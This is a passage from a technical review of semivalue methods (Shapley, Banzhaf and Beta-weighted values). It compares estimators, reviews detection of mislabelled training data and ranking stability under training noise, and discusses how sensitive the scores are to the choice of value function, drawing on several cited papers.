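One fits a function $f$ to a sample of coalition values, using a type of function whose scores can be computed exactly, such as a linear function or a set of decision trees. One then uses random coalitions to estimate the score of the remaining error, $v - f$, and corrects the score of $f$ by that estimate. The variance is low when $f$ fits well, because the remaining error is small. Even if $f$ fits badly, the result is unbiased, provided that the coalitions used for the correction were not used to fit $f$. To ensure this, the researchers divide the sample into $k$ parts and correct each fit with the part that was left out of it.

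They prove that with $m \ge k^2 d/(\varepsilon\delta)$ evaluations, the squared distance between the estimated and true scores is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most $\varepsilon$ times a weighted sum of the squared errors of the worst fit. The bound is of little direct use for retraining because it can require more evaluations than there are coalitions. With 15 features, $k = 10$ and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, it requires 150,000 evaluations, but there are only 32,768 coalitions.

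In practice far fewer are enough. These are the average relative squared errors of estimated Shapley values over eight data sets, with $40d$ evaluations:

| Method | Error ($\times 10^{-4}$) |
|---|---|
| Random orders (Permutation SHAP) | 14.8 |
| Kernel SHAP | 8.8 |
| Leverage SHAP | 4.6 |
| Regression-adjusted, linear | 5.4 |
| Regression-adjusted, trees | 1.4 |

The gain is larger for other weightings. Across 12 Beta and Banzhaf-type weightings, the tree version's average error was 390 times lower than that of the best earlier estimator, from WeightedSHAP. The test favoured the tree version because the models being explained were random forests, which trees can imitate well. A retrained model's accuracy as a function of its features may be harder to fit.

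The budget of $40d$ would be realistic for retraining. It comes to 600 training runs for the 15-feature strength data. At the 0.36 seconds per run implied by the exact TabM computation, these runs would take under four minutes, slightly less than the Owen method took. The user would get an estimate of the Shapley value or of another semivalue they chose.

Liu, Lee and colleagues combine this idea with the allocation rule. Their method, EASE, uses a fifth of the evaluations for a first round, fits a simple function $f$, and then samples most heavily from the coalition sizes where the remaining errors matter most for the chosen score. This is Neyman allocation with the spread of the errors in place of $\sigma_j$. They also choose $f$ to minimize the variance of the final scores, whereas regression adjustment fits all sampled coalitions equally well.

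Two of the six tests on real data involved retraining, with 50 US states as the players. Each state contributed 500 training examples to an income model, and a coalition's value was the model's performance on Pennsylvania residents. EASE had the lowest error over most of the range of budgets, which went up to 200 evaluations per player, and its lead was especially clear in the two retraining tests. It also beat three rivals when it used the same type of fitted function as each of them, so the improvement came from the sampling and fitting. On simulated games, EASE was not always best for weighted Banzhaf values.

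### One set of samples for every weighting

*One Sample Fits All* separates the score from the sampling completely. It writes each marginal contribution as a difference between two averages:

$$\Delta_j(i) = \text{mean } v \text{ of size-}j \text{ coalitions with } i \;-\; \text{mean } v \text{ of size-}(j-1) \text{ coalitions without } i.$$

Every sampled coalition either contains feature $i$ or doesn't, so one training run updates an average for every feature. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* earlier used the same decomposition for the Shapley value. Once the averages are computed, one can apply any size weights without evaluating more coalitions.

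For one particular weighting, the best probability of drawing size $s$ is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{w_s^2}{s} + \frac{w_{s+1}^2}{d-s}}.$$

This is another allocation rule, but it uses a common bound on $v$ in place of the unknown standard deviations. To handle all weightings with the same samples, the method draws size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/\sqrt{s(d-s)}$, which is also the best choice for the Shapley value. With 100 features, it draws size 2 about 3.6 times as often as size 50, compared with 13 times for Kernel SHAP.

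The number of evaluations needed for a fixed accuracy grows no faster than $d\log d$ for all Beta weights with both parameters at least 1. For Banzhaf weights, the shared sample's guaranteed bound is $d^{3/2}\log d$, but sampling specifically for those weights restores the $d\log d$ bound. In tests that included retraining a small network on subsets of 24 training examples, the shared sample had the lowest error overall among methods that can estimate every weighting.

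Witter and colleagues found the opposite in feature attribution with $40d$ evaluations. For the Shapley value, the decomposition's median error was about 66 times that of the WeightedSHAP estimator, which it had beaten in its own tests. Those with 24 examples, however, allowed far more evaluations, up to 20,000 per player. The decomposition's variance also depends on how much $v$ varies between coalitions. The WeightedSHAP estimator measures $v$ with and without the feature on the same coalition, so most of that variation cancels. The decomposition's extra variance matters most when retraining with a small budget, unless one first subtracts a fitted function from $v$.

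### Training a network to predict the scores

FW-Shapley, the network that Panda and colleagues tested on images, explains a new input without sampling. Its training minimizes a regression loss like Kernel SHAP's, so it doesn't require the exact scores. If the network's loss is $L$ and the exact scores would give $L^*$, the expected distance between the network's scores and the exact ones is at most $\sqrt{c\,(L - L^*)}$, where the constant $c$ depends on the weights and the number of players.

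Here the loss deliberately contains no correction factors, so the probability of sampling each coalition during training determines which semivalue the network learns. For Beta(1, $\beta$), the assumption that neighbouring sizes have nearly equal weights is harmless, because the regression weights it gives differ from the exact ones only by a constant factor. With four features and Beta(1,2), both sets of weights are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 3, the same as in the table of linear fits for decision trees. A perfectly trained network would therefore get every difference between two features right. For Beta($\alpha$, 1), the match is only approximate, and it is worst at the largest sizes, which have almost no weight.

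They also scored training examples from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. After 30 minutes of training, the network took 1.3 minutes for 26,000 test images, compared with 456 minutes for KNN-Shapley, a fast method based on nearest neighbours. The two were about equally good at finding mislabelled examples. However, the value function was a nearest-neighbour vote, which requires no retraining. A trained predictor saves time when thousands of inputs need scores, but feature importance by retraining needs only one set of scores per data set and learning method, so the predictor would be trained to produce just that one set.

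## Finding mislabelled training data: why small coalitions work better

The players can be training examples instead of features. The value $v(S)$ is then the accuracy of a model trained only on the examples in $S$, measured on separate validation data. A low score suggests that an example harms the model, perhaps because its label is wrong. In *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou found that small coalitions were best at revealing wrong labels, the reverse of what they found in their simulation with 100 features.

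### Why the signal fades

Adding one training example can change many of a model's predictions when the model has only a few examples, but usually changes none when it has hundreds. The average contribution therefore shrinks as coalitions grow, which would do no harm if the variation in contributions shrank at the same rate. Kwon and Zou's theorem describes how much the contributions vary.

Fix one example $z$ and draw the other $n-1$ independently from the data distribution. Let $S$ be a random coalition of $j-1$ of them, and let $h = v(S \cup \{z\}) - v(S)$. Write $\zeta_j$ for the variance of $h$, and $\zeta_1$ for the part of it that comes from a single member $Z_1$ of the coalition, which is the variance of $\mathbb{E}[h \mid Z_1]$. If $j$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$, and $\zeta_j/(j\zeta_1)$ stays bounded as $j$ grows, then

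$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_j(z))}{j^2\zeta_1/n} \to 1.$$

The denominator comes from the other examples' influence on the average. Each of them belongs to about a fraction $j/n$ of the coalitions, so its influence is scaled by $j/n$. Adding up $n$ independent influences gives a variance of $n\,(j/n)^2\zeta_1 = j^2\zeta_1/n$.

Nobody has proved that the ratio $\zeta_j/(j\zeta_1)$ stays bounded for typical models. Kwon and Zou plotted it for linear and logistic regression, and it fell as $j$ grew. The other condition limits the theorem to coalitions that are small relative to $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 14 for 200 examples, so the evidence about large coalitions has to come from experiments.

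The randomness in this theorem comes from which training data happened to be drawn. Since $\Delta_j$ is the exact average over all coalitions of its size, this randomness is separate from sampling error and value-function error, and evaluating more coalitions cannot reduce it. It can be ignored when measuring an example's value to this particular data set, but not when looking for wrong labels, because whether a label is wrong does not depend on the rest of the sample.

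The theorem does not say that the variance grows as $j^2$, because $\zeta_1$ is defined separately for each coalition size and usually falls as $j$ rises. Suppose the "model" is just the average of its training values, which are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let $v(S)$ be minus the squared distance between that average and the true mean. An example with value $b$ then has an expected contribution of

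$$\frac{2 + \frac{1}{j-1} - b^2}{j^2} \qquad (j \ge 2).$$

For larger $j$, $\zeta_1$ is about $4b^2/j^4$, so the variance of $\Delta_j$ is about $4b^2/(j^2 n)$. It falls as coalitions grow. But the standard deviation falls only as $1/j$, while the expected contribution falls as $1/j^2$. These are the figures for $b = 1$ and $n = 500$:

| Size $j$ | Expected contribution | Standard deviation | Ratio |
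|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 0.000004 | 0.00018 | 0.02 |

At size 500, the score depends mostly on the chance error in the average of the other values. Suppose the other 499 values average −0.045, a typical error when the true mean is 0. Adding an outlier with value 5 moves the average to −0.035, closer to 0, so the outlier gets a positive leave-one-out score. Adding an ordinary value of −1 moves the average to −0.047, so that value gets a negative score. In coalitions with a single other member, the outlier raises the expected squared error from 1 to 6.5, and the ordinary value lowers it to 0.5.

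Kwon and Zou found the same pattern in simulated regression and classification data with 500 training examples, and in four real data sets. The ratio of the average contribution to its standard deviation generally fell as coalitions grew.

### Fifteen data sets with flipped labels

To test detection, Kwon and Zou took 200 training and 200 validation examples from each of 15 classification data sets and flipped 10 per cent of the labels in both groups. They used logistic regression and repeated the experiment 50 times.

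In practice nobody knows how many labels are wrong, so the experiment used a rule that doesn't need that number. The rule splits the scores into two clusters and flags every example that scores at or below the mean of the lower cluster. The result was graded by its F1 score, which falls with both missed errors and false alarms.

The table shows averages over the 15 data sets. The second column, calculated from the weights, gives the average number of other examples that an example joins. The last column comes from a second experiment, described below.

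| Weights | Others in the coalition | F1 | Accuracy with 50 chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\Delta_2$ only | 1 | 0.442 | 0.750 |
| Beta(16,1) | 12 | 0.458 | 0.757 |
| Beta(4,1) | 40 | 0.451 | 0.757 |
| Shapley | 100 | 0.411 | 0.749 |
| Beta(1,4) | 159 | 0.259 | 0.612 |
| Beta(1,16) | 187 | 0.228 | not reported |
| Leave-one-out | 199 | 0.178 | 0.564 |

Leave-one-out was useless for finding mislabelled examples, since flagging all 200 examples would give an F1 score of 0.18. One reason is that its scores are coarse. Each score is a single difference between two accuracies, and with 200 validation examples, accuracy changes in steps of 0.005. Many examples must therefore have the same score, often exactly 0. The other weightings average over many coalitions, so they can separate examples more finely.

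Beta(16,1) beat the Shapley value on 13 of the 15 data sets, tied on one and lost on one. It also beat a leading detection method that uses the classifier's uncertainty and averaged 0.42.

Using only the smallest coalitions was slightly worse than averaging over sizes. Kwon and Zou explain that training often fails with so few examples. For instance, if both examples in a coalition of two have the same label, the model can't learn to tell labels apart. Averaging therefore helps here too, but for a different reason than in the feature simulation, where it reduced estimation error.

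The best coalition size may depend on the number of features. Beta(4,1) beat Beta(16,1) on five of the seven data sets with at least 32 features, and on none of the eight with fewer. This is weak evidence, because the differences on individual data sets are close to their standard errors. But the pattern is plausible, since a model with more coefficients needs more examples to make useful predictions.

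Randomly flipped labels may be easier to detect than real mistakes, which tend to involve examples that people also find confusing. Kwon and Zou therefore turned to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where earlier work had estimated that 5.85 per cent of the test images are mislabelled. They looked for errors within each of the ten pairs of classes that are most often confused. Beta(16,1) again did best, but its average F1 score was only 0.225. On the three pairs with the most errors, all of them pairs of tree species, it scored 0.307, compared with 0.273 for the uncertainty method.

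### Subsampling, adding and removing

The last column of the table comes from an experiment in which Kwon and Zou trained a model on 50 of the 200 examples. They drew examples with higher scores more often and never drew those with negative scores. Choosing the 50 uniformly at random gave an accuracy of 0.722. The Shapley value's accuracy was only 0.008 below that of the best weightings here, while Beta(1,4) and leave-one-out did much worse than random selection.

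A second theorem in the paper shows that sampling by Beta scores gives an estimator with the lowest possible variance as the data set grows. It can't explain these differences, because it covers every weighting with $\beta \ge 1$, including Beta(1,4). It also concerns an example's effect on the fitted estimate rather than on accuracy, and it doesn't specify how much data the result requires.

In two further tests, Kwon and Zou retrained the model after each change to the training set. In the first, they started with 10 random examples and added the others, highest score first. Accuracy rose fastest with Beta(16,1). In the second, they started with all 200 examples and removed them, lowest score first. The Shapley value did slightly better than the rest, which they attribute to the large size of the coalitions they were removing examples from.

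Matching the coalition size was not enough for Beta(1,4) to win the removal test. The summary measure covers the removal of the first 100 examples, so the training set had between 100 and 200 members throughout, and Beta(1,4) concentrates on that range. Its scores are probably too noisy to benefit from the match. Equal weights seem to be a compromise between the sizes relevant to removal and the sizes at which the signal is clear.

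### What changes between examples and features

In *WeightedSHAP*, Kwon and Zou say that small coalitions are preferable in data valuation because they capture label errors better, but they "observe that it is not necessarily true in the attribution problem". Three differences between the two problems help explain why.

Training examples are much more redundant than the features in the simulation. Two hundred examples all help to determine the same few coefficients, so removing any one of them changes the model little. In the simulation, even 99 other features could not replace one that the model used. Training examples behave more like the near-duplicate features, for which leave-one-out also failed.

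The model's role also differs. A fixed model already has a coefficient for every feature, and a small coalition only hides most of the input. A feature can then receive credit for absent features, which can be misleading. A small coalition of training examples produces a different model, which depends heavily on each example. Each example also stands in for similar absent ones, but this helps find errors because a wrong label contradicts the absent examples, while a correct label tends to agree with them.

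Retraining alone doesn't make small coalitions best, however, since they did badly when the players in the retraining experiments were features.

Finally, the tasks differ because AUP includes a leave-one-out contribution, which connects it to the largest coalition, while finding wrong labels has no such connection.

### When the labels are clean

Choosing the best training set of a given size is harder than finding errors. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, studied the common practice of keeping the examples with the highest Shapley values. For each data set and size, they compared the selected subset with 50,000 random ones. When the labels were clean, the selected subset was slightly better or worse than the average random subset. When they flipped many labels, it came close to the best of the 50,000 or surpassed it.

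They use a theorem to explain the success on noisy data. Suppose there are $k$ clean examples, and replacing a bad example with a clean one never lowers $v$, whatever else is in the training set. Then the $k$ examples with the highest Shapley values form the best set of size $k$.

This result doesn't favour equal weights, because every semivalue compares two examples by a weighted sum of the effects of such replacements. Under the same condition, no semivalue would rank a bad example above a clean one, and the weights would only change the size of the gap between their scores. In practice the condition can fail in large coalitions, as it did when the outlier corrected the average of 499 other values.

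With clean data, the difficulty is that good examples can duplicate each other. Wang and colleagues give a case with three contributors and validation data drawn equally from three sources. Contributors 1 and 2 both hold data from the first two sources, and contributor 3 holds data from the third. Each source counts as solved once someone in the coalition has supplied data from it. The average marginal contributions to coalitions of size 0, 1 and 2 are (2/3, 1/3, 0) for contributors 1 and 2 and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for contributor 3. The Shapley value is the mean across sizes, so it is 1/3 for all three.

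The best pair of contributors is contributor 3 and one of the others, which gives an accuracy of 1. The Shapley values can't identify this pair. Weights that favour small coalitions do worse, because they rank the two duplicates highest, and that pair has an accuracy of only 2/3. The weights that work best for finding errors can therefore be the wrong ones for assembling a varied data set.

### A different way to add up the scores

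Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, keep the Shapley value but change how it is used. Their method, NASH, gives each training example a separate score for every validation example. The score $\phi_i(q)$ is the Shapley value of training example $i$ when a coalition is worth 1 if its model classifies validation example $q$ correctly and 0 otherwise. This requires no extra training, because accuracy is the average of these zeros and ones. NASH then looks for the set $M$ of the desired size that maximizes

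$$-\sum_{q} \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{i \in M} \phi_i(q)\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number that the user sets. It adds one training example at a time, always the one that raises this total most. Once the chosen examples have a high combined score for some $q$, further help with that $q$ counts for little, and the method turns to validation examples that still need support.

In the three-contributor case, contributors 1 and 2 each have scores of (1/2, 1/2, 0) for the three sources, and contributor 3 has (0, 0, 1). NASH takes contributor 1 or 2 first and then contributor 3, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Adding up each contributor's scores would bring back the three-way tie.

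Tian and colleagues justify the method by assuming that a training example never helps with a given $q$ in one coalition and harms it in another. In a check on one data set, at most 0.16 per cent of any training example's sampled contributions violated this assumption. However, contributions of 0 count as consistent, so an example that rarely changes a prediction would have a low violation rate even if it sometimes helped and sometimes harmed.

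The tests of NASH used small tabular data sets with 200 training examples and language data sets with thousands. For the language models, BERT and Llama-2-7B, a faster approximation of fine-tuning replaced retraining for each coalition. In the main tests, which had no added noise, keeping the examples with the highest Shapley values was sometimes no better than choosing at random, while NASH beat both at every selection size. With up to 30 per cent of the labels flipped, keeping the highest-valued examples beat random choice by a wider margin, but NASH still did better.

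Tian and colleagues measured success by validation accuracy, which they had also used to compute the scores. NASH uses the validation examples one by one, so it has more opportunity than the usual method to overfit them. Measuring accuracy on a separate test set would show how much of the gain remains.

They also replaced the Shapley value in NASH with other semivalues. The Shapley value was best overall. Beta(16,1) and Beta(4,1) did well when the selected share of the data was small but fell behind as it grew. Beta(1,4) and Beta(1,16) tended to do worse at every share, even when the selected set was nearly as large as the coalitions they emphasize. All these comparisons used NASH, so the ranking of the semivalues could differ for someone who just keeps the highest-scoring examples.

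The pattern resembles Kwon and Zou's tests of adding and removing examples. The size of the training set the user wants to build is a reasonable starting point for choosing the weights, but noise in the large coalitions is a reason to favour smaller ones. Someone choosing a tenth of a large pool could start with Beta(4,1), and someone discarding a tenth could start with equal weights. For finding wrong labels, the size of the final training set matters less, and Beta(16,1) has performed best.

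## Training with random outcomes: weights that keep the ranking stable

Kwon and Zou valued training data with logistic regression, which gives the same model each time it is trained on the same examples. Neural networks start from random weights and process the data in random order, so two training runs on one coalition can end with different accuracies. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, measured how this randomness affects rankings. They took 2,000 images from CIFAR10, flipped 10 per cent of the labels and gave each weighting 50,000 coalition evaluations. They repeated the training with five random seeds and compared the resulting rankings. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

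One could define $v(S)$ as the average accuracy over all seeds, but estimating that average takes many training runs per coalition. Wang and Jia instead asked which size weights keep the ranking stable when $v$ is noisy.

### The safety margin

Take two training examples $a$ and $b$, and suppose that $a$ is the better one. For each coalition size, average $v(S \cup \{a\}) - v(S \cup \{b\})$ over the coalitions $S$ that contain neither. Wang and Jia consider only value functions for which this average is at least some $\tau > 0$ at every size, because otherwise the tiniest disturbance could swap the two examples. The safety margin is the length of the smallest disturbance that ties or reverses the order of some such pair:

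$$\mathrm{Safe}(\tau; w) = \min_{a \ne b}\; \min_{v}\; \min_{\hat v} \sqrt{\sum_{S} \big(\hat v(S) - v(S)\big)^2},$$

where $v$ ranges over the value functions that separate the pair by $\tau$, and $\hat v$ over those that tie or reverse it under the weights $w$. The sum covers all $2^n$ coalitions of the $n$ examples.

Their theorem states that no semivalue has a larger safety margin than the Banzhaf value. The proof uses the coalition weights $u$ from the linear fits in the section on decision trees. The difference between two scores is the sum of $u_{|S|+1}[v(S \cup \{a\}) - v(S \cup \{b\})]$ over all $S$, and these weights sum to 1. In the worst case the separation is exactly $\tau$ at every size, so the scores also differ by $\tau$. The shortest disturbance that closes this gap moves $v(S \cup \{a\})$ and $v(S \cup \{b\})$ towards each other in proportion to $u$, which gives

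$$\mathrm{Safe}(\tau; w) = \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{2\sum_S u_{|S|+1}^2}}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of squares over the $2^{n-2}$ coalitions $S$ is smallest when all of them have equal weight, as they do under Banzhaf.

The formula in the paper lacks the 2 under the root, so its margins are all too large by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Leave-one-out makes this easy to check. Its two scores differ by $v(N \setminus \{b\}) - v(N \setminus \{a\})$, and moving each of these values by $\tau/2$ creates a tie. That disturbance has length $0.71\tau$, while the paper gives $\tau$. The order of the weightings is unaffected. These are the corrected margins, in multiples of $\tau$:

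| Weights | 4 examples | 10 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Shapley | 1.34 | 4.13 | 49 |
| Banzhaf | 1.41 | 11.3 | $4 \times 10^{14}$ |

Besides Banzhaf, weights that alternate between two values for odd and even coalition sizes reach the maximum, but Wang and Jia see no natural reason to use them. The construction that works for any number of examples also cannot produce these weights when there are four or more.

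The figure of $4 \times 10^{14}$ is large because the length adds up disturbances over $2^{100}$ coalitions. The Banzhaf order stays the same under any disturbance whose root-mean-square size per coalition is below $0.35\tau$. The Shapley order can change if just four values each move by about $25\tau$ in the worst direction: those of $a$ alone, $b$ alone, everyone but $a$, and everyone but $b$.

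Random seeds produce random noise rather than worst-case noise. If the noise is independent across coalitions with standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two exact scores has a standard deviation of $1.41\sigma$ under leave-one-out, $\sigma/49$ under Shapley with 100 examples, and practically 0 under Banzhaf. The Shapley value therefore already suppresses most of this noise, and getting the rest of the Banzhaf advantage would require training a model on every coalition.

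### One sample of coalitions for every example

In practice the noise depends on the estimator. Wang and Jia toss a fair coin for each training example to decide whether it joins a coalition, train a model on that coalition, and repeat this $m$ times. The score of example $i$ is the average accuracy of the models trained with it minus the average accuracy of those trained without it. As in *One Sample Fits All*, every training run is used to estimate every score.

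If $v$ lies between 0 and 1, the number of evaluations needed to keep all scores within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability $1 - \delta$ grows as $\log(n/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. Estimating each example's contributions separately takes $n$ times as many. Both methods need another factor of $n$ to bound the length of the whole error vector instead. Wang and Jia also prove that any estimator needs at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ evaluations to keep every score within $\varepsilon$. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) later replaced the two averages with a regression on the sampled coalitions.

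The guarantee is too loose to explain the CIFAR10 result. With the constants from the proof and 50,000 coalitions of 2,000 images, it bounds the error in each score at about 0.09 with 95 per cent confidence, but a single image probably changes the accuracy by less than 0.001.

The difference in sample reuse explains more. For the Shapley value, 50,000 evaluations cover 25 random orders of 2,000 images, so each score averages 25 differences between two noisy accuracies. Independent seed noise of $\sigma$ then gives the score a standard deviation of $0.28\sigma$. A Banzhaf score compares two averages of about 25,000 accuracies each, so its standard deviation is only $0.009\sigma$. Much of the gap between 0.038 and 0.856 may therefore come from the estimators, and Wang and Jia caution that their results depend on which estimators are used.

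The five runs also used the same coalitions and changed only the seeds, so they shared any sampling error, which made their rankings agree more. Suppose all 2,000 images had the same true value, and $v$ varied across the sampled coalitions with twice the standard deviation of the seed noise. The Banzhaf scores would still have a correlation of about 0.8 between runs, because each run would repeat the same accidental ranking. Drawing new coalitions for each run would have avoided this.

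Wang and Jia avoided both problems in a smaller experiment. They used only 10 training examples, so they could compute exact scores, and they added independent Gaussian noise to $v$. The Banzhaf ranking was again the most stable, as expected from its larger margin.

### Fitting the weights to the noise

The safety margin gives a disturbance the same length whichever coalition it affects, but training noise can depend strongly on the coalition. Wang and Jia work out the case of a linear model with one coefficient, trained by gradient descent from a random start. After $T$ steps with step size $\eta$, the variance of the coefficient is the starting variance times

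$$\Big(1 - \eta \sum_{k \in S} x_k^2\Big)^{2T}.$$

With 50 steps of size 0.01 and every $x_k = 1$, training on one example leaves 37 per cent of the starting variance, while training on ten leaves 0.003 per cent, so small coalitions are far noisier here. Wang and Jia nevertheless prefer a worst-case definition, because the noise distribution is intractable even for this model and because software bugs, hardware faults or attacks may also affect $v$. They list the assumption of arbitrary noise as a limitation when the source of the noise is known.

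Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, model the noise instead. They use the semivalues in which each of the other examples joins the coalition independently with a fixed probability $p$. The Banzhaf value is the case $p = 1/2$. The sample-reusing estimator still works if it samples coalitions by including each example with probability $p$ instead of 1/2.

In their model, each training example has two random factors, one that applies when it is absent and one that applies when it is present. The noise in $v(S)$ is the product of the factors that apply. With $\sigma_{11}$ for the variance of the "absent" factor, $\sigma_{22}$ for that of the "present" factor and $\sigma_{12}$ for their covariance, the noise on a coalition of $s$ examples has variance $\sigma_{11}^{n-s}\sigma_{22}^{s}$. Li and Yu call a semivalue robust if the random scores have low entropy,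 a measure of how spread out they are, in the worst case with this covariance. If $\sigma_{12}$ is smaller than both variances, the most robust semivalue has

$$p^* = \frac{\sigma_{11} - \sigma_{12}}{\sigma_{11} + \sigma_{22} - 2\sigma_{12}}.$$

When the variances are equal, $p^* = 1/2$, which gives the Banzhaf value. If $\sigma_{11} = 1.5$, $\sigma_{22} = 0.5$ and $\sigma_{12} = 0$, each added example cuts the noise variance to a third, and $p^*$ rises to 0.75, which puts more weight on the larger, less noisy coalitions.

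Li and Yu fitted this model to real training noise on two data sets, using 10 training examples from each. The fitted probabilities, 0.526 and 0.534, gave the most stable rankings. For 20 larger data sets, most with 1,000 training examples, they tried every $p$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 instead of fitting the model. The most stable ranking came from a $p$ below 1/2 on 16 data sets, above 1/2 on three, and at exactly 1/2 on one. The best values ranged from 0 to 0.85. On the phoneme data, the fit to 10 examples gave 0.534, but the best value with 1,000 examples was 0.85.

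The noise model may not explain these differences. With $\sigma_{12} = 0$ and 1,000 examples, even a hundredfold rise in noise variance from the empty set to the full set would move $p^*$ only to 0.499. A $p^*$ of 0.25 would require a correlation above 0.99 between the noise on a coalition and on the same coalition plus one example. The training examples may also differ more from one another at some coalition sizes than at others. Rankings agree better when the true differences are larger, even if the noise is the same.

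### When the stable ranking is less informative

Numbering the training examples in the order of the file gives a perfectly stable ranking that says nothing about their quality. That score isn't a semivalue, but stability and usefulness can also conflict among semivalues. Li and Yu flipped 20 per cent of the labels and flagged the lowest-scoring 20 per cent of examples, so that guessing would give an F1 score of about 0.2. Three of their data sets illustrate the range of outcomes:

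| Data set | Weights | Rank correlation between runs | F1 for wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2dplanes | Banzhaf | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| | Beta(16,1) | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| | Shapley | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Covertype | Banzhaf | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| | Beta(16,1) | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| | Shapley | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Letter | Banzhaf | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| | Beta(16,1) | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| | Shapley | 0.20 | 0.34 |

On the first two data sets, Beta(16,1) found many more of the wrong labels than Banzhaf, although its ranking changed more between runs. Among the values of $p$ that Li and Yu tried, the best for finding wrong labels was never the most stable. The best value was 0.05 on 13 of the 20 data sets, which means coalitions of about 50 when there are 1,000 examples.

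Wang and Jia's own tests, with neural networks on 13 data sets, also give mixed results. When they trained a model with more weight on high-scoring examples, Banzhaf scores gave the best accuracy, or tied for it, on 11 data sets. They report that Banzhaf performed best overall at finding wrong labels, and it had the highest F1 score on six data sets, more than any other method. But its average F1 score over all 13 was 0.33, compared with 0.35 for the Shapley value. On the nine smallest data sets, the averages were 0.39 for Banzhaf, 0.42 for Beta(4,1) and 0.44 for Shapley.

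The theorem cannot detect this loss, because it assumes a minimum separation $\tau$ that is the same at every size and gives no credit for larger separations. As the section on mislabelled data found, examples differ most in small coalitions. The noise does favour $p = 1/2$: with $m$ sampled coalitions, independent noise gives a score a standard deviation of about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m\,p(1-p)}},$$

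which is 2.3 times larger at $p = 0.05$ than at $p = 1/2$. The smaller coalitions are still the better choice if the examples differ more than 2.3 times as much there. This calculation covers seed noise only, and sampling error would change the threshold.

### Changing the value function itself

Averaging over seeds removes training noise, but the analyst still has to decide what $v$ measures. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, changed $v$ in ways that an analyst could defend, using three classification and two regression data sets. They varied the minimum coalition size for training, up to a tenth of the data, and gave smaller coalitions the value of an untrained model. For regression they compared the mean squared error with its square root, and for classification they varied the relative penalty for false alarms.

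All three changes moved the median training example substantially in the Shapley ranking. The Banzhaf ranking was much steadier when the treatment of small coalitions changed, because the Banzhaf value gives small coalitions little weight. Under the other two changes, it was about as unstable as the Shapley ranking. If someone discards the lowest-scoring tenth of the data, the choice of $v$ determines whether 2 to 5 per cent of the examples are kept.

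The three-feature game from the first section shows that a change of scale can alter a ranking. Shapley and Banzhaf both tie features 1 and 2, because feature 1's value minus feature 2's is 4 − 3 = 1 when each is alone and 4 − 5 = −1 when each joins feature 3. After squaring every value, these differences are 7 and −9, and feature 2 ranks first. After taking square roots, they are 0.27 and −0.24, and feature 1 ranks first. Diehl and Wilson point out that leave-one-out avoids this problem. It subtracts different values of $v$ from the same total, so any increasing transformation leaves its order unchanged.

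In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026), adding noise points to a nearest-neighbour classifier's data set left the original points' Banzhaf values unchanged but reduced their total Shapley value by more than 25 per cent. Small coalitions probably explain this too, since even a distant point can be among the nearest neighbours when few others are present.

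Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, compared rankings under different measures of accuracy on eight data sets, with the same sampled coalitions and trained models for each measure. The table gives rank correlations for five of them:

| Data set | Accuracy and F1: Shapley | Accuracy and F1: Banzhaf | Accuracy and log-loss: Shapley | Accuracy and log-loss: Banzhaf |
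|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 | 0.14 |
| Credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 | 0.38 |
| Wind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| CPU | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 | −0.53 |
| Pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.01 |

The Banzhaf rankings based on accuracy and F1 agreed with each other more than the corresponding Shapley rankings did on seven of the eight data sets. When log-loss, which also penalizes misplaced confidence, replaced F1, the Banzhaf rankings agreed less than the Shapley rankings on five of the eight.

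Tamine and colleagues explain such patterns by coalition size. Let $\Delta_j$ and $\Delta'_j$ be the contributions under the two measures. If contributions at different sizes are uncorrelated across training examples, the correlation between the two sets of scores is

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j^2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta_j, \Delta'_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta_j)}\,\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta'_j)}}.$$

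A weighting therefore keeps the ranking stable when it emphasizes coalition sizes at which the two measures agree. On the Titanic data, the two quantities from which accuracy and F1 are computed agreed most at middle sizes, which suits Banzhaf. On a breast-cancer data set, they agreed at all sizes, and the choice of weights made little difference.

Tamine and colleagues also found Banzhaf the most stable when they mixed two error measures for regression, which seems to conflict with Diehl and Wilson's result for squared errors and their roots. But Diehl and Wilson recorded how far single examples could move, while Tamine and colleagues measured how far the error measure had to shift before a given number of pairs swapped places. Shapley values also depend on $v$ in work on language models. *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (Tamine, Sakhi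 and colleagues, 2025) found that the values of sources of human-preference data varied with the reward model used to score the results.

### What this suggests for features and surrogates

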